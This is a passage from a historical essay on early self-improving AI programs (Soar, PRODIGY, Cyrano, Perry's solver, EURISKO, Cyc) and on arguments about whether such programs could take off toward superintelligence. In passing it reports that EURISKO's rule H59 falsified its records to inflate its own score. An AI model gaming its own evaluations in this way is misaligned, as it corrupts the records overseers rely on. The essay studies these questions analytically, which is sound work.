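| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |

In the magic square task, five new rules, called chunks, made Soar four times slower, although it needed far fewer actions. Out of several dozen tasks in the project's history, only the last four in the table had chunks that took so much computation.

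The trouble came from the matcher, the part of Soar that checks which rules apply. It searches for every way to fit each rule's conditions to the facts in memory. Suppose a rule's conditions describe a ten-step route through a network in which every point leads to four others. The matcher has 4 routes after the first step, 16 after the second and more than a million after the tenth. In general, if each of *D* conditions can match in *B* ways, the work is at least *B* to the power *D*.

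Some chunks took a lot of computation to match, mainly because some facts had many possible values, such as a point with many neighbours, which gave the matcher many possibilities to follow up. The number of conditions mattered less. Chunks that took a lot of computation had about 23 conditions on average, and those that took little had about 18.

Soar could not fix this by learning, because the matcher was a fixed procedure that did not use anything Soar knew about searching efficiently. Putting the conditions in a better order cut the matching work in the four slow tasks by half to three quarters, but finding the best order could take an hour for a single rule. The researchers also changed the description of the eight-puzzle so that it marked each tile as in or out of place. This shrank the average chunk from 34 conditions to 22, and each action then took 4 times as long as before learning,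 instead of 6.7 times. As with EURISKO's slots, a better representation helped, but people had to supply it.

Tambe and colleagues' main solution was to forbid descriptions that let one condition match in many ways. The computation needed to match a rule then grows only in proportion to the rule's length. But the restricted language may need many more rules to describe the same task, according to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper on the same problem.

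### The utility problem

Steven Minton had met a more general version of this difficulty in PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules for guiding its own search. He called it the utility problem. A program has to test a rule again and again to see whether it applies, and most of these tests may come to nothing. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore require the total benefit of a rule to exceed the total cost of testing it. A rule is worth keeping if

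time saved per use × share of tests in which it applies > average cost of a test.

Suppose a rule saves two seconds whenever it applies, but it applies in one test out of 100. It saves 20 milliseconds per test on average. If each test takes 30 milliseconds, the program runs faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct and sometimes very useful.

PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and discarded rules that took more time to use than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's 1988 book, that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. The surviving rules made it two to three times faster at stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Hand-written rules did only slightly better.

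Seconds saved are a much clearer measure than EURISKO's Worth, but PRODIGY could still credit useless rules with some of the savings that came from good ones, so it might discard the wrong rule. People also helped it learn by giving it practice problems in order of increasing difficulty, because it learned better rules from simple problems. For each subject, they supplied ways of simplifying rules.

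Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices or from steps that undid earlier progress. EURISKO's best-known lesson, not to change AND, also came from a failure.

Zito-Wolf was surprised that Minton's gains were not larger, because a rule that removes one bad option at every step should help more as problems get longer. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths, and with two there are 1,024, about 58 times fewer. Over twenty steps, the difference is more than 3,000-fold. Minton's results did not clearly show this pattern, though Zito-Wolf thought the tests or the way the book presented them might be the reason.

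He also saw a more basic limit, that PRODIGY could learn only what its knowledge of the subject and of its own workings already implied. It derived each rule by proof from that knowledge, so it could not learn a generalisation from experience, for example.

*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a theoretical analysis of the program, supports this view. It explains why the method fails to speed up some kinds of problem and predicts that another program, STATIC, can sometimes match PRODIGY's performance just by analysing and transforming a problem's original description. In those cases, the gains were available from the start, like those an optimising compiler finds in existing code. Once PRODIGY had extracted them, more practice of the same kind would have added little.

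### Cyrano

Haase wanted Cyrano to keep forming new concepts, which Soar and PRODIGY could not do. He built it around closure, the requirement that a program be able to use its discoveries to make further ones.

By his count, multiplication was only one editing step away from AM's starting concepts and the divisors of a number were only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because these concepts guided its later search.

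Haase's first version of Cyrano copied most of EURISKO's control structure and its way of storing concepts. In April 1986, he reported that this prototype had reproduced about half of AM's published performance. He also said that Cyrano started from operations on sets and arrived at numbers and several operations on them. This was an achievement, since critics had doubted whether AM worked as Lenat described, but the prototype added no new mathematics.

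Haase then redesigned Cyrano to store every concept as a type in a network ordered from specific to general. The program could use a relation such as "has the same length as" to group matching objects and make each group a new type, such as "lists with five elements". Operations on the objects would carry over to the new types. Joining a list of two elements to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists would become addition. Cyrano could then look for relations among the new types and group those types in turn.

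Cyrano evaluated its concepts by looking for regularities in examples. To test whether an operation preserves a relation, it collected pairs of inputs that had the relation and checked whether the outputs had it too. Doubling preserves "less than", for instance, so 6 is less than 10 just as 3 is less than 5. Cyrano could define a new concept based on a confirmed regularity, which led to further hypotheses. Haase also replaced EURISKO's numerical priorities with groups of related tasks, so inflating a score would presumably have done less to promote a rule like H59.

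Haase expected that Cyrano would eventually have to improve its own heuristics as well. As its vocabulary grew, more and more of the possible combinations would be dead ends, so a fixed search method would do worse over time. The design allowed Cyrano to study its own performance for this purpose. But in 1986 its tasks could only generate examples. Haase hoped for new insights within six months.

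Eleven months later, in March 1987, Haase wrote that Cyrano had not yet advanced far enough to show how to choose among possible new abstractions. He had implemented one test, which rejected a relation if the groups it produced were too large to distinguish much. Beyond that he could only speculate. Closure had given the program plenty of material, but this made the choice harder. Because Cyrano was still unfinished, we can't infer much from its difficulties in 1987 about how far a completed version could have gone.

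### Schmidhuber's levels of learning

Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis for his first degree, at the Technical University of Munich, was about programs that learn how to learn. It started from genetic programming, in which people normally write the procedure that makes the random changes. Schmidhuber proposed evolving that procedure too, then the procedure for changing it, and so on, with no fixed top level. Lenat had tried to avoid such levels by letting a single set of heuristics work on everything, including itself.

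Schmidhuber and two fellow students wrote a working genetic algorithm that year in the programming language Prolog. The program corresponds to the ordinary bottom level. The unlimited series of levels was a proposal that the computers of the time could hardly have tested.

The difficulty is judging the higher levels. A procedure for changing programs is good if it produces good programs, so a fair test has to include many of them. Suppose it takes 1,000 programs to judge one such procedure, and 1,000 procedures to judge one method of improving procedures. Judging one method then takes a million test runs, and judging one candidate at the next level takes a billion. At ten runs per second, a million would take about 28 hours and a billion more than three years.

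Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine does without the levels, since it can rewrite any part of itself.

### The doctor and the patient

Perry thought of recursive self-improvement independently in about 1965, the year Good's paper appeared, when he was in high school. He began graduate school at the University of Colorado in 1976 with this topic in mind, and received his PhD for it in 1984. He described the project in Cryonics (1999), a magazine about freezing people in the hope of reviving them later.

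The story reached a wider audience through the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Finney (1999) summarised the article in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* and called the two copies of the program the "doctor" and the "patient", which were not Perry's terms.

Perry's program could work on any problem he described in four parts: a starting object, a program that offered ways to change it, a program that put the result into finished form, and a program that scored it. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the object is a list of cities, and a shorter tour gets a higher score. The solver's performance depended on how well it chose among the available changes.

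The solver was itself a piece of Lisp code, so Perry could give it the problem of finding a better solver:

1. The doctor starts with a copy of itself, the patient.
2. It changes the patient's mix of heuristics and measures the patient's "IQ", which is its average score, from 0 to 1, on a set of computer-generated problems.
3. When the time is up, the improved patient becomes the new doctor and starts work on a copy of itself.

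This is a very direct test of recursive self-improvement, because anything that makes the patient a better solver should also make it a better doctor. The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX 11-780, a common research computer of the time. The solver's IQ rose, but after two or three rounds it could not improve itself any further in the time allowed. Perry described it as still "very far from spectacular".

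Some of the improvement carried over to a travelling salesman problem that was not part of the IQ test. When Perry tried the old and new solvers on it, the new one usually found a shorter tour in the same number of steps. Measured by computing time, though, the new solver was clearly better only when the solvers began with a simple heuristic. Its steps apparently took longer, as Soar's had.

Finney suggested two reasons for the stall. The program may have reached a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. It may also have become harder to improve because a smarter program is more complicated. He defined "intelligence gain" as the increase in intelligence divided by the increase in complexity. If a program becomes 50% smarter and 25% more complicated, its gain is 2 and progress can speed up. If the same improvement makes it 100% more complicated,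 its gain is 0.5 and progress fades.

A local optimum fits what Perry reported. The second explanation is harder to assess because he gave no figures for how complicated the solvers became. It also assumes that his program had to understand the solvers, but the program mostly had to choose changes and test them. Extra complexity may therefore have hurt it mainly by slowing the tests.

The same day, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI, replied that Finney's hypotheses were too elaborate for such a simple program. He thought the program had stopped for the same reason as EURISKO, because a limited set of heuristics can make only a limited set of improvements. After that, a program may work faster but not "in qualitatively new ways". He also predicted that a faster computer would only have produced the same results sooner (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re*).

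Cryonics shows that Perry was more hopeful about speed. According to figures he cited, the PC on his desk was 10,000 times as fast as the VAX. It could have repeated the original run in about half a second and done 20 months of the VAX's work in 90 minutes. He planned another run, which would have been a good test of Yudkowsky's explanation, because Perry had shown only that the solver got stuck within a time limit. If the solver had stopped at the same IQ with thousands of times more computing, the heuristics would have been the more likely cause.

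By then, Perry also thought he had found a flaw in the idea of snowballing. Suppose a solver called Pete can turn itself into a smarter solver, Joe, in 24 hours. If both face a problem that would take Joe a month, Pete can spend the first day becoming Joe and finish only a day after him. Joe's advantage is therefore small on any sufficiently long problem. Perry concluded that Minsky's "spiral of acceleration" had a built-in limit.

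But this limits only how far Joe can get ahead of Pete. If a day of self-improvement took Pete from human level to far beyond it, Pete would be a day behind Joe, but both would be far ahead of people. So the argument is no reason to expect a slow takeoff. Perry's results are better evidence against snowballing, at least for a program like his.

### What changed, what judged it and what stopped it

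Schmidhuber's levels and Cyrano were unfinished, so the evidence of stalling comes from Soar, PRODIGY, Perry's solver and EURISKO. Each relied on a part it could not usefully improve. For Soar this was the matcher and the chunking procedure, and for PRODIGY it was the method of proof. Perry's solver could choose only from the changes he had made available, and EURISKO's operators were mostly fixed. This makes it less likely that EURISKO stalled because of a quirk in Lenat's design, although all these programs came from small groups using slow computers.

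| Program | What changes | What judges the change | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and slots | Worth scores, with Lenat's help | Most new heuristics were useless, and changes to its control code caused bugs |
| Soar | Its stock of rules, which only grows | Nothing; it keeps every chunk | Chunks only saved repeated work, and some slowed it down |
| Cyrano | Its vocabulary of types and operations | Regularities in examples | Unfinished in 1987, with no good way to choose among new abstractions |
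| Schmidhuber's levels | Programs, and the procedures that change them | The performance of the programs they produce | Mainly a proposal; higher levels were too expensive to test |
| Perry's doctor and patient | The patient's mix of heuristics | Average score on test problems | No further improvement after two or three rounds |

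## Arguments that such programs could not become self-aware or exceed their limits

All of these programs stalled or remained unfinished, but in the early 1980s some people wrote about EURISKO as though it had begun to have a mind. Forsyth (1984), in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, credited it with "a rudimentary self-consciousness" because it spent much of its time monitoring its own performance and recorded its findings as rules that applied to itself. Johnson called it "the Computer with a Mind of its Own" in the title of his article, but in the text he claimed only that EURISKO "arguably displays the rudiments" of an ability to learn from experience, with some help from Lenat.

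Haase recalled in 1987 that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". But no automated super-mathematicians had followed, he wrote. He does not say who had this dream, so his remark is better evidence of a mood than of a definite prediction.

A sceptic could argue that a program returns only what its author put in, that EURISKO's records about itself did not make it self-aware, or that every attempt at open-ended self-improvement had stopped making progress. People often confuse these arguments, but a program without self-awareness might still take off.

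### What the author put in

Ada Lovelace made the first of these objections in 1843, about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Precis of The creative mind*, a summary of her book on creativity, the philosopher Boden (1994) accepts that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but denies that this settles whether it can come up with creative ideas.

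Programmers often cannot predict what their own programs will find. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) traces this to the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and a colleague wrote in the late 1950s. People could tell such programs what sorts of things to try without knowing which would work.

Lenat considered a subtler form of the objection, that AM's heuristics looked obvious and general to him only because they implicitly encoded known mathematics. If so, AM found prime numbers because centuries of work on them had shaped his intuitions. He did not believe this. He proposed that any discovery program should use the same methods in several fields and make at least a few useful discoveries that are new to everyone. He admitted that AM did poorly on both standards, but thought EURISKO met them.

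AM did find some things that Lenat had not known. Boden mentions a theorem about maximally divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat had never heard of such numbers, so he could not have planned for AM to find them, but the concept was not new, because Srinivasa Ramanujan had written about it in 1915. Boden concludes that AM produced many ideas that were new to it but very few that were new to history, and that its exact degree of creativity is unclear.

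EURISKO's fleets are a better test, because Lenat had not foreseen the winning design. Boden also says that one of EURISKO's ideas received a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to an expert. *Computer Models of Creativity*, a later article, identifies the idea as a design for a three-dimensional chip and cites Lenat's work from 1983. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, says more modestly that "some novel designs and design rules have emerged" from three experiments. A patent would not show how much of the design came from the program.

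People also steered EURISKO heavily. Russell Greiner, who worked on the program with Lenat, drafted *Overview of EURISKO* in March 1981, a few months before the first tournament. He wrote that nearly everything in the system was explicit and easy to modify, but that the user still made "almost all of the significant changes" (Greiner 1981). He expected EURISKO to start improving itself in the near term. His draft includes a long conversation, which he labels imaginary, in which the program questions a chip designer and then works out how to store the answers. Anyone who missed the label would have greatly overestimated what EURISKO could do. Even after the tournament, Lenat claimed 60% of the credit for the fleet.

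The objection is wrong if it means that a program cannot surprise its author, but an author's choices can still limit a program. Boden's example is a program that drew acrobats. It could draw an acrobat with one arm hidden behind somebody else, but never a one-armed acrobat. Its drawing procedures had two arms built in, and it had no separate entry such as "number of arms: 2" that another rule could change to 1. In her view, most creative programs of the time could likewise explore a space of possibilities but could not change it.

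She counts EURISKO among the exceptions because it had heuristics for changing heuristics. Its rules and slots were like the missing entry for arms, in that other rules could find and alter them. Lenat had chosen the control loop and most of the editing operators, and the program could not usefully change those in the same way.

### What EURISKO knew about itself

EURISKO's records about itself were unusually thorough. Lenat noticed that a statement such as "the size of ships is large" has at least six meanings, including that each ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the program's units for ships take up a lot of memory. He therefore put "My" in front of the name of any slot that described a unit as a piece of data. For example, the energy gun's MyCreator slot named Lenat, who had typed in the unit, while a Creator slot would have named the gun's inventor.

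These were the main records:

| Subject | What EURISKO recorded |
|---|---|
| A unit | The person or heuristic that created it, when and how; its size; how useful it had been to the program, at first and later |
| A task | Each time it reached the top of an agenda, the reasons for it, how long it took and what came of it |
| A heuristic | Its running time, the units it had created, and how often some of its actions had failed |
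| A function in the control loop | The average time and memory it needed, and how much these varied |

EURISKO created some of the records itself. After defining a slot for the part of a heuristic that makes conjectures, it defined two more to record how often that part ran and how often it failed.

Lenat had a practical reason for having programs study heuristics. He pointed out that a running program can record and inspect its own behaviour, which made heuristics a convenient subject for automatic research, like mathematics or games. In molecular biology, by contrast, a program could propose experiments but could not carry them out.

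The program stored facts about people in the same format. If a new user wrote *j* for the square root of −1, for example, EURISKO could infer that the user was probably an engineer. Rules about weapons, users and other rules all worked by reading and changing slots. If reading a slot about an energy gun does not make the program aware of energy guns, it is hard to see why reading a slot about a heuristic would make it aware of itself.

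Forsyth's own example, the rule against machine-made rules that soon deleted itself, supports this. He says the program arrived at the rule by noticing that human rules tended to be better than its own. But EURISKO had also recorded that this rule was machine-made, and it did not infer that the rule would delete itself.

Human self-awareness may be a lower standard than it seems. Minsky argued that people are only very slightly self-aware and that most of what they believe about their own minds is guesswork. He thought machines could in principle do better if they could examine their own mechanisms while working. A program might have trouble tracking its own activity as it runs, but it could solve this by keeping records. EURISKO's record of where each rule came from was probably more accurate than most people's memory of where they got their ideas.

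But Minsky also thought that a program would need enough common sense to understand the records, and that nobody knew how to provide it. Once programs had it, he saw no special problem in giving them the insight to "understand, change, and improve themselves". In his article, published a few months after EURISKO's second win, he wrote that researchers still did not know how to make machines improve themselves in interesting ways. EURISKO had the records but understood little of them, as its mistake about why energy guns failed had shown.

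Other critics would deny that even a much better program could be self-aware. Boden reports the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, so the symbols mean nothing to the computer. She replies that a running program also makes the computer do things, some of which are the sorts of thing that make understanding possible in people and animals, but she does not claim that any computer fully understands anything. Another objection is that only a conscious being can judge its own ideas. Boden answers that a program might do so by applying suitable criteria. She leaves open whether a computer could be conscious, partly because nobody knows how to ask the question clearly.

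Haase made a point similar to Searle's about AM's bags of T's, but he allowed that one could call it "merely a philosophical complaint". AM's arithmetic worked regardless of what the T's meant to it. Haase was more concerned about the lack of closure in CANONIZE, and fixing that could have got AM further even if Searle is right.

A takeoff does not require self-awareness. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, not one that has experiences. Perry's solver improved copies of itself using only a list of possible changes and a test score. Self-awareness is not sufficient either. People are self-aware and carry their own source code as DNA, but as Yampolskiy notes, they do not understand how that code produces their intelligence.

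A self-improving program does need accurate records of what works, and H59 had shown that a rule could falsify them.

### The bootstrap fallacy

The most direct argument against a takeoff relies on experience. Many AI researchers regarded the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy", after the impossibility of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines the arguments for and against this view.

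The hope of such a machine goes back to Alan Turing. In 1950, he estimated that sixty programmers as fast as himself would need fifty years, or 3,000 years of labour, to write a program with an adult's intelligence. He suggested writing a program with a child's mind instead and educating it. Hall puts the education at less than 1% of that labour, since it would take part of one adult's time for about 20 years. The difficulty is writing a program that can learn well enough to benefit from the education.

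Hall grants that nobody had managed this, although self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. In the following decades, programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their programmers had fixed, while more general programs improved mainly when somebody reprogrammed them. Hall finds it ironic that sceptics cited AM and EURISKO most often, because these two came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. Genetic programming, still an active field in 2007, had reached the same limit as the number of possible programs grew.

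Evidence from animals and people also appears to support the sceptics. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn fastest as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, rather than getting more intelligent at an ever-increasing rate.

Sceptics also argue on theoretical grounds that any learner good enough to be useful must be limited. Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some explanations of its experience to others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it general but too slow for large problems. For example, AM's bias towards short Lisp definitions helped it only in elementary mathematics.

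Hall accepts that many machines have such limits, but he denies that all possible machines must. He compares learning with computing. A pocket calculator can do only certain sums, but a general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. He suggests that learning may have a similar threshold, which he calls "universality", above which a program can improve itself without limit. If this threshold exists, the failures of programs below it don't show what a program above it would do.

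A program could reach human level without being universal. It might be able to build another program as intelligent as itself, which could then build a third, without any of them being more intelligent than the first. Running faster would not make it universal either. Hall calculated that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level program 1,000 times faster, enough to complete a college course in ten minutes. But it might still learn only what a person could learn with more time.

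Hall gives reasons to think universality is possible. Solomonoff had proved that an ideal method of prediction would discover any regularity in any data. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He therefore thinks no theorem could set a fixed limit on how good they can get.

Evolution faced the same problem as AM. Each new structure increased the number of possible next steps, so if this growth always stalled a search as it did AM's, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life. Hall infers that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex. He quotes McCarthy, who wondered in 1969 how genes could represent such a variety of animals and still let small genetic changes produce so many interesting results. Lenat wanted EURISKO's slots to have the same property. But evolution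 took billions of years, so it is better evidence that such a process can continue than that it can be fast.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but the community appears to have no upper limit on what it can learn, because it can replace one way of thinking with another. Hall also uses this example to answer the argument about bias. Many scientists have the wrong bias for a given problem, but a community can try many biases and eventually find one that fits. He argues that if engineers can build one human-level machine, they can also build a community of them.

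This example proves less than he suggests. Science has advanced partly because more people do it, with more money, and a few centuries without an obvious limit do not show that there is none. But science has not stalled at a disappointingly low level, which is what the sceptics say always happens. They generalise mostly from small programs and from animals that cannot do research.

Hall concludes that self-improvement could continue without limit only in a community of programs with the abilities of research scientists. He suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, though he allows that there may be a more elegant way to achieve it than a community. EURISKO was nowhere near this standard. It was a single program with one scoring system, and Lenat himself did much of what a community would do, such as rejecting bad ideas and suggesting new ways to represent a subject.

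Because of these requirements, Hall expected a slower takeoff than some writers feared. He estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers of 2007 could run a human-level AI, and that turning even a complete theory of the mind into software would take years. According to Yampolskiy, Hall also argued that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at designing it.

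Some of this reasoning now looks weak. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. Programming is now one of the things language models do best, and systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use them to rewrite their own code. A community of programs might also form quickly. Yampolskiy lists instant copying among software's advantages, so a single program with a research scientist's abilities could become thousands once enough computers were available.

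### Formal limits

Some limits on self-improvement do not depend on past failures. Yampolskiy collected arguments from physics, logic and the theory of computation, and they apply at very different levels:

| Limit | What it prevents | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of computation | Unlimited speed and memory | Far above human level |
| Perfect solutions | Improvement at a game such as checkers, once a program plays it perfectly | Only in tasks that have a best answer |
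| Unsolvable problems | A program that can solve everything | At every level, including ours |
| Hard classes of problem | Fast, exact solutions to every large problem of certain kinds, if a widely held conjecture is true | At every level, though approximate solutions are often good enough |
| Rice's theorem | A general test of whether any given program is, for example, intelligent | At every level, though people can still test particular programs |
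| Löb's theorem | A consistent formal system's proof that everything it proves is true | In programs that must prove a change is safe before making it |
| Accumulated errors | Reliable improvement over many generations | Possibly at any level |
| Difficulty of understanding oneself | Deliberate redesign of the whole system | Possibly well below human level |

Most of these limits would not have stopped EURISKO from reaching human level, because people face them too. No programmer can decide for every possible program whether it is intelligent, but programmers still write and test useful software. Löb's theorem is a difficulty for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which relies on proof. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine tried out their changes instead, so they did not need to prove that their own reasoning was sound.

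A result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney looks more damaging. He considered a program that writes an improved successor, which writes another, and so on, with no information coming in from outside. The first program and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th program, because you can run the series and stop at the right place. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits, so after a million rewrites the description is only about 20 digits longer than the first program, plus a fixed amount for the instructions. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

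This is a mathematical version of the objection that a program returns only what its author put in, and it has a similar weakness. The rules of chess fill only a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows most of those moves. The rules of Traveller likewise determined which fleets would beat which others, but working this out was hard. Mahoney's measure does not count such work. It also does not apply to a program that keeps learning from books or experiments, since these supply new information.

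Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. Since the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. This works only if "can solve" includes everything a program could eventually learn to solve, so it does not rule out a program learning to solve problems it cannot solve yet.

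The last two limits in the table are the most relevant to EURISKO. Yampolskiy warns that harmless-looking errors may build up from one generation to the next until the program misjudges its successors or breaks down. EURISKO's changes to its own Lisp code caused many bugs, but a program that keeps old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can go back to one that worked.

Yampolskiy calls the difficulty of understanding oneself the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A program may be too complicated for it to understand, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. Even a program that understands itself completely at first may lose that ability as it improves, if each gain in intelligence adds a lot of complexity.

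EURISKO's failure to improve its control loop looks like an example of this obstacle. But a program does not always have to understand all of itself at once. EURISKO could improve some of its heuristics after Lenat had broken them into small pieces, and Perry's solver improved its copies without analysing them. The obstacle plausibly explains where EURISKO got stuck, but it does not prove that every program at its level must get stuck there.

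Yampolskiy concludes that the known upper limits are probably very far above human intelligence, so a process that eventually stopped could still produce what people would regard as superintelligence. He is much less certain how intelligent a program must be for the process to start. He guesses about human level but does not rule out something lower.

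## Lenat's claim that knowledge was the missing part, and the Cyc project

By 1987, Lenat believed AM and EURISKO had stopped because they knew too little about the world. He had first blamed a lack of heuristics, then the way the programs stored them. He now argued that people keep having new ideas because they can draw on a vast stock of general knowledge, and that a program with a similar stock might keep going too. He spent the rest of his life trying to build such a program.

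Lenat set out this view with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They thought the programs probably had enough methods. They saw the trouble as a "Catch 22", in which a program that knows little to begin with cannot learn much quickly.

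### Three hypotheses

According to what Lenat and Feigenbaum called the Knowledge Principle, a program does a hard task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. Their main example was Dendral, an expert system that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures it had to consider fell as its programmers added more chemistry:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
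|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb about mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemical principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules about nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched the whole list, but it was easier to ask chemists how they avoided the search. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many narrow jobs could be done competently with only 50 to 1,000 rules. Each new rule helps more than the last until a program reaches that level, after which most new rules cover rare cases.

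Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis held that problem solvers often need more general knowledge to fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then common sense, such as turning the device off and on. Expert systems lacked this general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined one for skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a rusty car because of its reddish spots. They admitted that they had less evidence for this hypothesis than for the Knowledge Principle.

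They also proposed the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis, which holds that people understand intelligence too poorly to work it out in theory, so researchers should build programs whose results can surprise them and prove them wrong. EURISKO had surprised Lenat and proved him wrong about what would ultimately limit it. He had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations.

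But there is little evidence that a lack of general knowledge stopped EURISKO. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe no run in which AM or EURISKO had more general knowledge and lasted longer. In the closest experiments, Lenat gave AM heuristics about numbers and geometry, which only raised its hit rate slightly or delayed its decline. These results don't refute the Breadth Hypothesis, because the added heuristics were specialist rules, but they suggest that knowing more about the subject at hand was not enough, which fits poorly with the Knowledge Principle.

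### New heuristics by analogy

Knowing that water flows downhill has no obvious use in number theory or fleet design. Lenat thought such knowledge would help through analogy, and he had already planned how this would work in Cyc, the project he began at MCC in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, give an example in which the program compares medicine with warfare:

1. Cyc has matched bacteria with enemy soldiers, drugs with weapons and infection with invasion.
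2. It finds a military rule with no medical counterpart, such as sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within.
3. It suggests creating a medical version, and replaces most of the military terms with the matching medical ones.

This could be a better source of heuristics than EURISKO's small edits, because the program would start from a complete rule that already works elsewhere. By Lenat's account, EURISKO had once done something similar. It had found that symmetry was desirable in microchips, but not why, and later cited that finding when it made its Traveller fleets symmetrical.

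But breadth also produces bad analogies. Lenat and colleagues point out that a jury has 12 members and that doughnuts come in twelves, a match of little use. A program with a million entries has about a trillion pairs to compare, and most would be worthless too. AM already had too many combinations to try, and more knowledge could make this problem worse.

Lenat and Feigenbaum put off the problem of finding the relevant entries until Cyc was finding many distant analogies by slow search. They planned to ask people at that point how they narrowed the search down. John McCarthy raised a related difficulty in 1987. Suppose a program has facts about horses and about children's birthday parties, but none that connect them. If someone proposes bringing a horse to a party, the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages and what to do about any who are frightened. Even with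 both sets of facts, it needs a way to choose which ones to combine.

### The predicted threshold

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that learning would speed up as a program came to know more. They proposed three stages:

1. People enter a large, broad body of knowledge by hand.
2. Once the program knows enough to understand ordinary text, it learns faster by reading.
3. When it has learned what people already know, it continues by doing its own research.

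On their graph, people enter knowledge at a fairly constant rate, while the program's rate of discovery starts near zero and rises. They placed AM and EURISKO so far to the left that the discovery curve was still almost flat.

Suppose people enter 100,000 facts a year, and each year the program discovers new facts equal to 5% of those it already knows. With 10,000 facts, it discovers only 500 a year. With 2 million, it discovers 100,000, as many as people enter, and after that it adds more than people do. But if each new fact is harder to find than the last, that percentage may fall as fast as the total grows. In that case, the program keeps discovering 500 facts a year, no matter how many facts people enter.

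A program that followed the rising curve would have much of what a takeoff requires. But Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that no one would find out whether discovery sped up or slowed down beyond the frontier of human knowledge until the program had passed it.

They thought the first stage required fewer than a million frames, which are records much like EURISKO's units. Three estimates gave roughly this number. One was based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each, another on the number of words in a few languages, and the third on the assumption that a person stores four new items per waking hour until adulthood. They expected a program to need only 20–50% of this shared knowledge.

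The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each estimate depended on a guess about what counts as one item. Two years later, Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) put EURISKO's knowledge at about 10,000 things and a six-year-old's at about a billion. He was presumably counting smaller items, but the discrepancy shows how uncertain the location of any threshold was.

### Lenat's timetable

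Lenat was unusually willing to give dates and sizes:

| Forecast made in | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Cyc would cover a 30,000-article encyclopedia in about a decade, after 150 years of labour |
| 1987 | Cyc would need under a million frames, 200 years of labour, $50 million and a decade, then perhaps another decade of learning from language |
| 1989 | Cyc would grow from half a million entries to about 50 million by the end of 1994, then learn mostly by itself |
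| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public over the internet |

An assertion is a single statement in Cyc's logical language. In 1989, Lenat joked that the answer to the question in the title of his paper was "September 1, 1994", ten years after the Cyc project began.

The labour was so great because his team had to enter knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. For Cyc to make the same inferences, the team had to enter that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of them, that news of famous people spreads, and that an old enemy would take an interest. They also built a hierarchy of human goals to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

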